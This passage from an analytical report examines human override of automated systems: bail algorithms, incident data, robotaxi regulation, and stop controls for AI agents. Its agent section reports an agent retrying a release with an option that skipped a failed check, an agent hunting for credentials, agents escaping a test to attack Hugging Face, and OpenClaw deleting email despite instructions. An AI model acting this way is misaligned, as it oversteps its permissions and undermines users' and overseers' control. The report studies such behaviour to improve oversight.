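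Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to an override by giving professional radiologists an algorithm's predictions. On average, the predictions made correct decisions more likely only when the radiologists also had contextual information. Medical AI has improved a great deal since then, so these results may not apply to doctors using current systems.

A broader review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination showed losses on decision tasks and gains on creative tasks. Adding a person tended to worsen the result when the AI was better than the person, but otherwise the combination tended to do better than either alone.

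This is a demanding comparison, since a doctor with an AI might do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the doctor alone. But if the pattern holds, reviewing every decision will improve accuracy less as AI gets better. The case for an override would then depend more on preventing rare, serious errors, and averages over ordinary cases are least informative about those.

### Measuring automation bias

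People can also fail to override when they should. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias: errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong instruction. They cite the UK Post Office, where misplaced faith in a faulty accounting system contributed to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Cases like this show how much damage automation bias can do, but not how common it is.

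Bail courts offer better measurements of how much a recommendation can change a decision. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's advice changed from release to detention. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), the recommendations changed decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges weren't just responding to new information about the defendant.

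Albright's explanation is that a mistake harms the judge less when an algorithm recommended the decision, because the judge can share the blame with it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) also supports the idea that blame matters. It found that just before an election, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

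These figures don't measure automation bias, because following a machine is a bias only if the person accepts its errors too readily. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to defer more often, but the Patriot crews that fired on allied aircraft deferred too much. People may also reject an algorithm because they have seen it err, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Counting how often people agree with a machine can't distinguish good judgment from either tendency, so a useful test has to include cases where the machine is known to be wrong.

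### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

The studies so far are mostly about single decisions. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, to study whether anyone stopped AI systems that were causing harm. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents using rules fixed in advance. Perez resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

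In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or another part of government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

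Perez's "stop" is much broader than an emergency button. It includes Microsoft taking its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after Tay began producing racist posts. Some of the 32 technical cutoffs may also have triggered automatically.

Of the 972 incidents that no one stopped, 340 had a stop available. The other 632 had none, although one would have been possible. Perez classified 506 of these as lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking the technology. Together with the incidents that someone did stop, this implies that people and institutions used an available stop only about two times in five.

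The missing element depended on the kind of system. For AI that acted over several steps with little supervision, including robots and self-driving cars, it was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Better engineering may therefore matter more for autonomous systems than the overall totals suggest. Someone stopped these systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for the least autonomous kind. Perez can't tell whether that's because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

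The database's biggest limitation is that it contains only reported incidents. Suppose 1,000 systems malfunction and people stop 900 of them before they do harm. If the database records all 100 harmful cases but only five of the 900 that people stopped, people will appear to have stopped fewer than 5%, when they actually stopped 90%. Perez's 80% therefore describes recorded incidents and can't be used to estimate how often overrides fail.

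The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five. These incidents were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower. But the five changes show that two models can make the same mistake.

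Some of the rules were debatable too. Perez treated the spread of deepfakes and other fabricated content as a legal gap, although reliable screening for it isn't technically feasible either. Classifying these cases as technical would make the legal gap much smaller. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash counted as a stop, but a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots, days after one ran into a small child, did not.

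### Green's objection to oversight rules

A rule requiring human oversight may give false reassurance if people often fail to correct machines. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight they require. He argued that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable, and that when one causes harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility because a person was supposed to catch the error.

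On this argument, a safeguard can leave the public worse off than no safeguard if an agency would not have dared to use the algorithm without it. Green has since said that many reviewers have a lot of cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of such reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They note that some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company could therefore have a legal reason to add a human reviewer who never changes a decision.

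COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, seems to fit Green's account. According to Perez, US courts kept using its scores for years after critics documented inaccuracy and racial skew. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores at sentencing, with some cautions. Judges could disregard a score in an individual case, but no institution had the job of reviewing the program and withdrawing it if necessary.

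The main reply to Green is that oversight can work if people design it properly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) agrees that involving a human should not be an end in itself, and describes the hope behind "effective" oversight as a human and a system making a better decision together than either could alone. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) summarizes research on what effective oversight depends on, including the system's technical design and the overseer's training, motivation and working conditions. It cites the legal scholar Enqvist, who argues that the results also depend on who oversees which process, and when.

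Some overrides improved results in field studies. Planners improved forecasts when they made large downward changes, merchants helped with growing products, and a tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm. But these gains were limited to particular cases and people, and the organizations didn't know about them until researchers analyzed the results. Requiring human review would not by itself have produced them.

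In the bail study, the algorithm predicted misconduct better than most judges did, so overrides caused much of the avoidable harm. This supports Green's first claim, that people are often poor overseers, but not the second, that oversight excuses the use of bad algorithms, at least as far as accuracy is concerned. The second claim is also harder to test, because it depends on whether agencies would have rejected flawed algorithms if they couldn't promise human oversight. Some might have used them anyway, with no one able to correct even an obvious mistake.

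Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

Researchers can test whether overrides improve results by blocking some of them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this in a retail pricing experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries, where they selectively blocked managers' changes to an algorithm's prices. A hospital or court could hardly block overrides at random when someone's health or freedom is at stake. But it could record each override and the reason for it, and give reviewers some past cases in which the right answer is already known.

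## Robotaxis built without a steering wheel or pedals

In the fall of 2012, Google decided that its self-driving software was good enough for employees outside the project to try. It lent them cars, and they let the software drive the freeway part of their commute. They promised to watch the road the whole time and knew that a camera in the car was filming them.

Google wrote in its project report for October 2015 that the volunteers had come to trust the car very quickly. One turned around to look for a laptop on the back seat to charge a phone while the car was traveling at 65 mph. Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but concluded that people find it hard to switch in and out of driving once a car has encouraged them to relax. It set out instead to build a car that would never need a driver to take over. In 2014 it unveiled a two-seat prototype with no steering wheel or pedals.

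This is the company's own account, published when the company was already promoting the new design, and it relies on anecdotes. But later research on takeover times supports it, as does the Tempe crash.

Google's tests were a reason not to depend on a driver, but a car that can handle every failure by itself can still have a steering wheel and pedals. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, carries passengers in modified Jaguars that still have these controls, while its competitor Zoox builds a car without them, as Levin explains in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*.

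### Why remove the controls

A steering wheel is no use to a passenger who can't drive, and robotaxi passengers may be drunk, asleep, blind or too young for a license. In 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, let Zoox demonstrate its car with passengers as young as eight if an adult rode with them. The conditions published in NHTSA (2025) do not require the adult to be able to drive.

Passengers can also do harm if they can reach the controls. *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Crowell, gives the example of a passenger who interferes with the automated driving by pressing a brake pedal, by accident or on purpose. A passenger who hasn't been watching the road is unlikely to correct many of the car's mistakes, so most of these overrides would probably be wrong. This is a good argument against controls that work at any moment,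 but a weaker one against controls that stay locked until a police officer or technician needs them.

Cabin space matters more for some designs than for others. Zoox's car can drive equally well in either direction and has two rows of seats that face each other, so neither row is permanently the front. A driver would need controls at each end or a set that could be moved. A company that converts an ordinary car doesn't have this problem.

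Leaving out the controls also saves the cost of a steering column, pedals and the parts that connect them. The saving per car is probably small compared with the cost of the sensors and computers, but it adds up over a large fleet. Amazon, which owns Zoox, hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year.

### Zoox's dispute with its regulator

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's safety standards. NHTSA can challenge a certification later, but it doesn't approve models in advance. According to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, NHTSA confirmed that no standard requires an accelerator pedal. But Standard No. 135 requires a foot pedal for the brakes, and other standards require things that help a driver see, such as windshield wipers and mirrors.

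In March 2022, NHTSA changed its rules on protecting people in crashes but kept the brake pedal requirement. Some news reports overstated the change, taking it to mean that cars no longer needed a steering wheel. It grew out of NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Automated Driving Systems* (2020), a proposal about cars that have ordinary seating but no manual controls. NHTSA proposed to apply the front passenger's protection requirements to what used to be the driver's seat, as AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Rulemaking for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* explains.

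Three months after the 2022 change, Zoox certified that its car met every applicable standard, although it had no pedals. NHTSA ordered the company to explain. In its reply, Zoox (2022) argued that the law calls for standards of performance and not for particular designs, so if a car can stop within the required distance, it doesn't matter what applies the brakes. Zoox cited a 2016 letter in which NHTSA had accepted that a car could apply its own brake, even though the rule's wording described the brake being "depressed".

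NHTSA wasn't persuaded that Zoox's certification was reasonable. In June 2025, Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* still defended the certification but asked for an exemption to settle the matter. The company said it would keep its existing robotaxis on public roads in the meantime. NHTSA granted the exemption that August, for demonstrations only, and Zoox applied for a commercial one less than three weeks later.

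This is a documented case of a developer contesting a rule that requires a manual control. The rule dates from a time when every car had a driver, who used the pedal to stop it, so it wasn't written to let people override an automated system.

### The 2026 exemption

On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced that Zoox could deploy its cars commercially. The exemption covers parts of eight standards and runs until July 31, 2028, according to the official notice, NHTSA (2026). It differs from the earlier one in several ways:

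| | Demonstration, August 2025 | Commercial service, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | Not allowed | Allowed, subject to state and local approval |
| Fleet | Listed cars only, with at most 50 running at once to begin with | Up to 2,500 cars a year for two years |
| Where the cars may drive | Approved roads in three areas, with speed limits of up to 25, 40 or 45 mph | As NHTSA authorizes, with changes as the technology matures; Zoox must publish maps |
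| Remote staff | A trained assistant on duty, ready at all times to stop each car | All remote operators must be in the United States |
| Reports to NHTSA | Include crashes and any stop in a traffic lane that lasts over two minutes without outside help | Include crashes and inappropriate stops |

Carrier Management (2026) is the source for the commercial conditions on staff, maps and reports. The cap of 2,500 cars a year is the most that NHTSA can exempt for one manufacturer, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It is also about 24 times the 105 cars that Zoox had at the time. The authorizations, which NHTSA can tighten or expand, and the agency's power to withdraw the exemption probably limit Zoox more than the cap does.

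To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that the car was at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* quotes NHTSA's acknowledgment that "there are no performance requirements" for software that replaces a human driver, and that the agency can't demand better driving when it decides on an exemption. So NHTSA could compare the car's stopping distance with that of a car with a brake pedal, but it had no standard for judging whether the software would notice a pedestrian in time to brake.

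### The missing evidence

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox hadn't shown its cars could drive safely. Its general counsel, Peter Kurdock, said there was "no data behind the promises", as Funk and O'Neil (2026) report in *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, answered that robotaxis never drive drunk or distracted, and that his agency responds quickly when they behave unsafely.

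Morrison's reply doesn't fully meet Kurdock's objection, because Kurdock wanted evidence before deployment and Morrison mostly offered supervision afterward. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, has said that most companies don't report how many miles their driverless cars travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them. Carrier Management reported on a study by the institute that found Waymo's driverless cars crash less than human drivers. That is encouraging for robotaxis in general, but Zoox uses different software in a different car.

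Some of the evidence Kurdock wanted may exist but not be public. Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of its application confidential, so the public could comment only on redacted versions, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026).

Zoox's fleet is too small to provide evidence about fatal crash rates yet. The United States has about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. If each of Zoox's 105 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 3.8 million miles a year and, at the national rate, average one death about every 22 years. A fleet of 2,500 would cover the same distance in about 11 months. A regulator that required proof about fatal crashes before allowing a large fleet would therefore have to wait decades. It could still ask for data on minor crashes, injuries and near misses, which accumulate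 much faster.

Among the other commenters, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly supported the exemption in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* (Crenshaw, 2026). TTD, a group of transport unions, asked NHTSA to reject the petition or require Zoox to keep operational control of its cars at all times.

Companies' own objections have often been about paperwork. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program, AV STEP, that would have offered exemptions to companies that agreed to report and disclose more. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, warned that for most applicants the burden of reporting would outweigh the program's benefits. Another industry coalition also complained of "new operational restrictions." NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected few companies to take part. These comments are evidence of resistance to oversight, but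 they don't show that the companies objected to letting anyone stop their cars.

### The brake pedal and the Cybercab

On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that only software will ever drive. Cars with manual controls would still need a brake pedal. Every car would still have to stop within the same distance as before, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

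The starting point for measuring that distance would change, though. In a car with a pedal, the measurement starts when the test driver's foot applies force to it. In a car without one, it would start when the software sends the command to brake. Neither test includes the time the driver or software needs to recognize the danger, so a car could pass even if its software were as slow to recognize a pedestrian as Uber's was in Tempe.

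The proposal also requires a system on board the car to control the brakes, so a company couldn't build a car that brakes only when it receives a signal from outside. This is sensible, since a car that loses its connection still has to stop.

NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days, to late August, and as of early December the change still appears to be only a proposal. The existing pedal requirement applies until a final rule takes effect, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

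That matters for Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that also has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began producing it without applying for an exemption. Axios reports that the company has long bet that the government would remove the outdated rules, and that it may self-certify the car. Levin wrote in InsideEVs in July that Tesla would need an exemption like Zoox's. InsideEVs has since reported that the driverless Cybercab is available in Dallas.

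Zoox's experience suggests that certifying a car without a pedal is risky under the present rule, but that the risk may be tolerable, since Zoox was still operating its cars three years after it made its disputed certification. NHTSA has said that it can't judge driving software when it considers exemptions. That may reassure Tesla about its camera-only system, but it doesn't remove the pedal requirement.

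If NHTSA finishes rewriting its standards, companies may no longer need exemptions for cars without a steering wheel or pedals. The agency presents this as an advantage in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. But NHTSA imposed the conditions on Zoox's maps, reports and remote staff as terms of its exemption, so a company that didn't need an exemption wouldn't have to meet such conditions unless another rule required them.

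NHTSA is working on the first federal performance standards for automated driving and is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for them. Morrison expects the standards before the end of the Trump administration. If the pedal requirement is removed before they are in place, the agency would have to rely mainly on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls.

### What replaces the wheel

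A passenger in a car without controls can usually still request a stop. Waymo's cars, for example, have a "Pull over" button on the passenger screen. The car first looks for a suitable place to stop, which may take a while on a busy road. A passenger who feels ill probably wants it to do this, but even a short search may take too long if there is smoke in the cabin.

The federal rules don't settle how passengers should be able to stop a driverless car or how the car should respond. In a comment on the brake proposal, AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run motor vehicle agencies in the United States and Canada, quotes NHTSA as "taking no position at this time" on either question. AAMVA wants NHTSA to settle both before it drops the brake pedal requirement. This seems reasonable, because a stop button that works differently in each company's car is hard to use in a hurry.

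The second replacement for manual controls is remote staff. In Zoox's demonstration program, remote assistants could give a car guidance or tell it to stop, stay stopped or pull over, and passengers could speak to the remote center at any time. NHTSA allowed remote driving only to recover a car, reposition it or carry out other short operations in the field.

One reason to restrict remote driving is *latency*, the delay while video travels to the remote center and commands travel back. If the total delay is 0.3 seconds and a car is traveling at 45 mph, or about 20 m/s, the car starts braking 6 m farther along the road than it would if the driver were inside. If the connection freezes for two seconds, the car travels another 40 m.

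The car does its own braking and can wait for a remote assistant's advice about a blocked lane, so a slow reply usually delays the car without increasing its stopping distance. This makes a bad connection much less of a problem, but only if the car is safe without remote help. Zoox had to report any loss of connection between a car and its operations center that lasted more than 15 seconds. A car going 45 mph travels about 300 m in that time.

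If a robotaxi gets stuck and nobody can help it remotely, someone has to move it in person. NHTSA therefore required Zoox to have field staff available who can reach any car and take control of it. Even a robotaxi without a steering wheel needs some way for staff to take over, though passengers can't.

### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

Remote assistance is affordable because cars seldom need it, so one person can serve many cars. This works as long as the cars need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

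Waymo explained in a blog post three days later that its software could handle a dark traffic light by treating it as a four-way stop. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm this choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the blackout, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

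This can happen suddenly. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request for help once every two hours, and each request takes an assistant one minute. On average, about eight assistants are busy, so a staff of 15 is more than enough. Now suppose a blackout makes each moving car send a request every ten minutes. The 15 assistants can answer 900 requests an hour, enough to keep only 150 cars moving. The other 850 are waiting, and the average wait is almost an hour.

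To serve that fleet properly during a blackout, the company would need about 100 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of help requests from the cars is cheaper. Waymo chose this approach and said it would update its software to give the cars information about power outages so that they could proceed more decisively. That should reduce the backlog, but it also removes a human check when the streets are least predictable.

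Waymo also said that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The company's own figure doesn't show how many cars got stuck, but it suggests that the software could often manage without help. For the stranded cars, the request for approval did more harm than good because it left them waiting at intersections for an answer.

### Emergency crews get an override back

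When a driverless car blocks the entrance to a street, firefighters have no driver to ask to move it. On July 8, 2026, Morrison wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. According to Reuters' *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (2026), the cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this unacceptable and said NHTSA would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its cars to update their software because they might not detect heavy smoke.

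California had already acted. In April its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that give emergency crews several ways to deal with a driverless car. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes them:

- Companies must give emergency crews access to the car's manual override system.
- Each company must provide a two-way communication link and respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds.
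- Local emergency officials can declare an area closed to driverless cars. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it, and no others may enter.

Some of these provisions took effect immediately, and the state is phasing in the rest. The department can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area. The rules set training and licensing standards for remote staff.

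The three measures cover different failures. An area closure works for a whole fleet but depends on the cars receiving the order and finding a way out. The communication link helps with a single car if someone at the company can move it. Manual access works without a connection, so it is the most useful of the three in a disaster that also disables the phone network.

The time limits are less demanding than they sound. A company can answer within 30 seconds without having moved the car. It has two minutes to send its instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take longer to leave. In a blackout, the same staff might have to respond to fire crews and hundreds of cars that need help at once. They could meet the 30-second limit by answering the fire crews first, but the cars would then wait longer.

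Manual access is harder to provide in a car without a steering wheel. In a converted Jaguar, a police officer can sit in the driver's seat once the automation is off. A car without a wheel needs another device, such as a portable controller, and the officer needs to know how to use it. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators cites this problem in arguing against removing the brake pedal. It wants driverless cars to keep manual brakes inside the cabin that passengers and emergency crews can use, and that override other commands in an emergency.

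AAMVA's proposal would bring back the risk of tampering that led designers to remove the pedal. A locked control, or one that only emergency crews can activate, would reduce that risk, though a stolen key or code could let someone else take the car. A brake pedal also wouldn't solve the most common complaint about these cars, that they stop in the wrong place, because a firefighter clearing a street needs to move the car.

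### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's general rules for driverless cars require a human supervisor. Under a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act, a car may drive without anyone at the controls only in an approved area and under "technical supervision" by a person who can deactivate the automated driving at any time. The supervisor doesn't have to watch every car continuously, but must respond when a car signals that intervention is needed.

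Suppose a broken-down truck blocks a lane, and the only way past it is across a solid line. The car may not break the traffic rule on its own authority. It must propose a maneuver and send the supervisor enough information to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the car drives around the truck itself, so this is remote assistance. (Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025.)

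The law also divides override authority in an unusual way, since the car must always obey the supervisor's order to stop but not always an order to go. If the supervisor specifies a maneuver that would endanger people, the car must refuse and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. This is a good arrangement because the supervisor sees the road only through cameras and may be missing something that the car's sensors have detected.

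No federal standard in the United States creates a comparable role. In 2025, NHTSA required Zoox to keep an attentive remote assistant on duty, but only as a condition of the exemption Zoox needed because its car had no pedals or mirrors. A Waymo Jaguar has both, so it can carry passengers with an empty driver's seat without that exemption or its conditions. The federal requirement for a remote human has therefore depended more on the car's equipment than on whether anyone is driving it. States such as California have some requirements of their own.

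Germany requires a robotaxi that loses its radio link to the supervisor to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. This is a sound precaution for a single car, but if a power cut took down the mobile network in a city full of robotaxis, they would all have to stop at about the same time.

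## Stop controls and approval prompts for AI agents

A user who wants to stop an AI agent first needs to know what is running. The agent may be working in several programs and accounts at once, sometimes through other agents it has started, whereas everyone near a robotaxi that is blocking a street can see which machine is in the way.

### The parts of an agent

The AI model in an agent only proposes actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email. A surrounding program carries them out and gives the model a list of available tools, such as a mailbox search.

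Suppose someone asks an agent to delete old newsletters from an inbox. The program passes the request to the model, which proposes a search. The program runs the search, using a credential (a password or digital key) that opens the user's email account, and gives the results to the model. The model proposes deleting 40 messages, and the program deletes them. The cycle continues until the model proposes no further action or someone interrupts it.

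Outside content also affects what an agent does. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes between the model, the environment where its actions run, and external content that can influence it. For example, one of the newsletters could contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction from the user. Deliberately planting such text is an attack called prompt injection.

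A rule in the program is more dependable than an instruction to the model. If the program won't delete emails until the user clicks a button, they stay in the inbox even if the model proposes deleting them all. If the user only tells the model "ask me first", the safeguard depends on the model still following that instruction an hour later.

### Where a person can intervene

| Point of intervention | What the person does | What may remain |
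|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Rejects it at an approval prompt | The agent, which may try another way to do the same thing |
| During a task | Interrupts the agent | Completed actions, background processes and other agents |
| At the account | Revokes the agent's credentials | The agent itself and its access to other accounts |
| Afterwards | Undoes what the agent did | Effects that nobody can reverse, such as an email someone has read |

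An approval prompt asks the user to permit the agent's next action before the program carries it out. Rejecting the action vetoes only that action, and the agent keeps working. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a software release failed a preliminary check and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, tried again with an option that skipped the check. A user who rejects one action may therefore have to reject the next few.

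An interrupt halts the agent partway through a task. The user can then end the task or correct the agent and let it continue, which Herrmann calls an intervention. But the agent may have started other processes that don't halt with it. People direct the agent OpenClaw by chat message to manage their email and calendars. Sending it the single word "stop" aborts the current run, but OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that the user has to ask the agent to run a separate command to stop background processes.

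An agent can also give parts of its task to sub-agents. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, whether they stop too depends on which command the user or another program sends. Sending "/stop" in a chat cancels the agent's work, its queue and its active sub-agents, and reports any it failed to stop. Another abort command stops the main agent but leaves its sub-agents running.

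When OpenClaw restarts after a shutdown, it automatically resumes recently interrupted sub-agents. This is convenient after a power cut, but unwelcome if the user shut the program down to stop them. An emergency stop on a machine, by contrast, must stay in force until a person resets it.

Claude Code users can also send a whole session into the background, where it keeps running. To check whether everything has stopped, they can use a command that lists the session's background work.

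Revoking a credential, for example by changing a password, can work even when the agent's program doesn't respond. But it doesn't halt the agent, and some services keep accepting a revoked digital key until it expires. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent that couldn't log in began searching for other credentials without asking. It is safer to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's observation that nobody can steal credentials from a *sandbox* (a closed-off environment with limited access to files and networks) if the credentials never enter it.

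Most actions by AI agents seem to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. But almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people routinely keep earlier versions of their work. The irreversible share could be higher in customer service, where an agent's mistakes may go straight to a customer. Reversible mistakes also do harm until someone notices them.

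The owner of a system can also shut out someone else's agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and about 700 of them attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Blocking can protect the target, but it can't shut down an agent running on another company's computers.

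### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended the program.

Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a small practice inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that her "check with me" instruction worked in the test but failed on her real inbox, which was too large. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent lost the instruction during compaction, which shortens a long conversation to make room for more. Compaction could remove the instruction because it was part of the conversation,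 but it would not have removed a rule enforced by the program.

Her attempts to stop the agent failed for a different reason. OpenClaw treated certain phrases as commands to abort only if the phrase was the whole message. Yue's screenshots show her writing "do not do that" and variations on "stop", but never the word by itself (PC Gamer, 2026). Someone told her afterwards that "stop" alone would have worked. Her messages probably reached the model as part of the conversation. In the current version of OpenClaw, a message sent during a task normally guides the agent without ending the task.

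A typed stop command works only if the user knows a phrase the program accepts. In a test version dated February 24, the day after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) added "do not do that", "please stop" and other phrases to its list of stop phrases, and made the program accept "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" with its exclamation marks. The phrase must still be the entire message, which is sensible because a user who asked the agent to add a stop to a travel itinerary might otherwise halt it by accident.

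A stop button on the screen would avoid the ambiguity, as would a command that nobody would type by accident. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* lists exact words, each preceded by an exclamation mark, that trigger a fixed action instead of going to the model as an ordinary message. Such commands are reliable for people who remember them, but someone watching an agent delete their inbox may not remember the right one.

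The evidence for this case is Yue's account and her screenshots. PC Gamer raised the possibility that the episode wasn't real, though Yue had little obvious reason to invent what she called a "rookie mistake". Accounts differ on how much she lost. The AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails, while the researcher Kate Crawford said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. A lost instruction and an unrecognized phrase are enough to explain what happened to Yue, without the resistance to shutdown that some models have shown in tests.

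### How supervision changes with experience

At the time of Anthropic's usage study, Claude Code required approval before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. The study compared users by how many sessions they had completed.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
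| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5%, among users with around 10 sessions | About 9% |

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than most people can watch attentively when little happens.

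Anthropic interprets the figures as evidence of a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. On this reading, supervision has shifted to the moments when it is more useful, and a user who turns off the prompts may be watching as closely as before.

That is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting make the figures weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt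 to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The comparison covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have preferred auto-approval from their first week, and they may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain some of the rise in interruptions, and that the default settings push new users toward approving each action.

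Among Anthropic's customers more generally, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The company suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

The agent can also return control without being interrupted. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% to seek approval. Another 12% happened because it lacked credentials or access, so a pause doesn't always mean the agent has recognized a risk. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

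Usage figures from other organizations are scarce. Jellyfish Research found in *AI Agent Autonomy* that more than 80% of long-running turns involved little supervision. Jellyfish sells software analytics, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its figure confirms that people leave agents to work alone, but not whether they step in when needed.

### Whether people read approval prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company blamed "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times.

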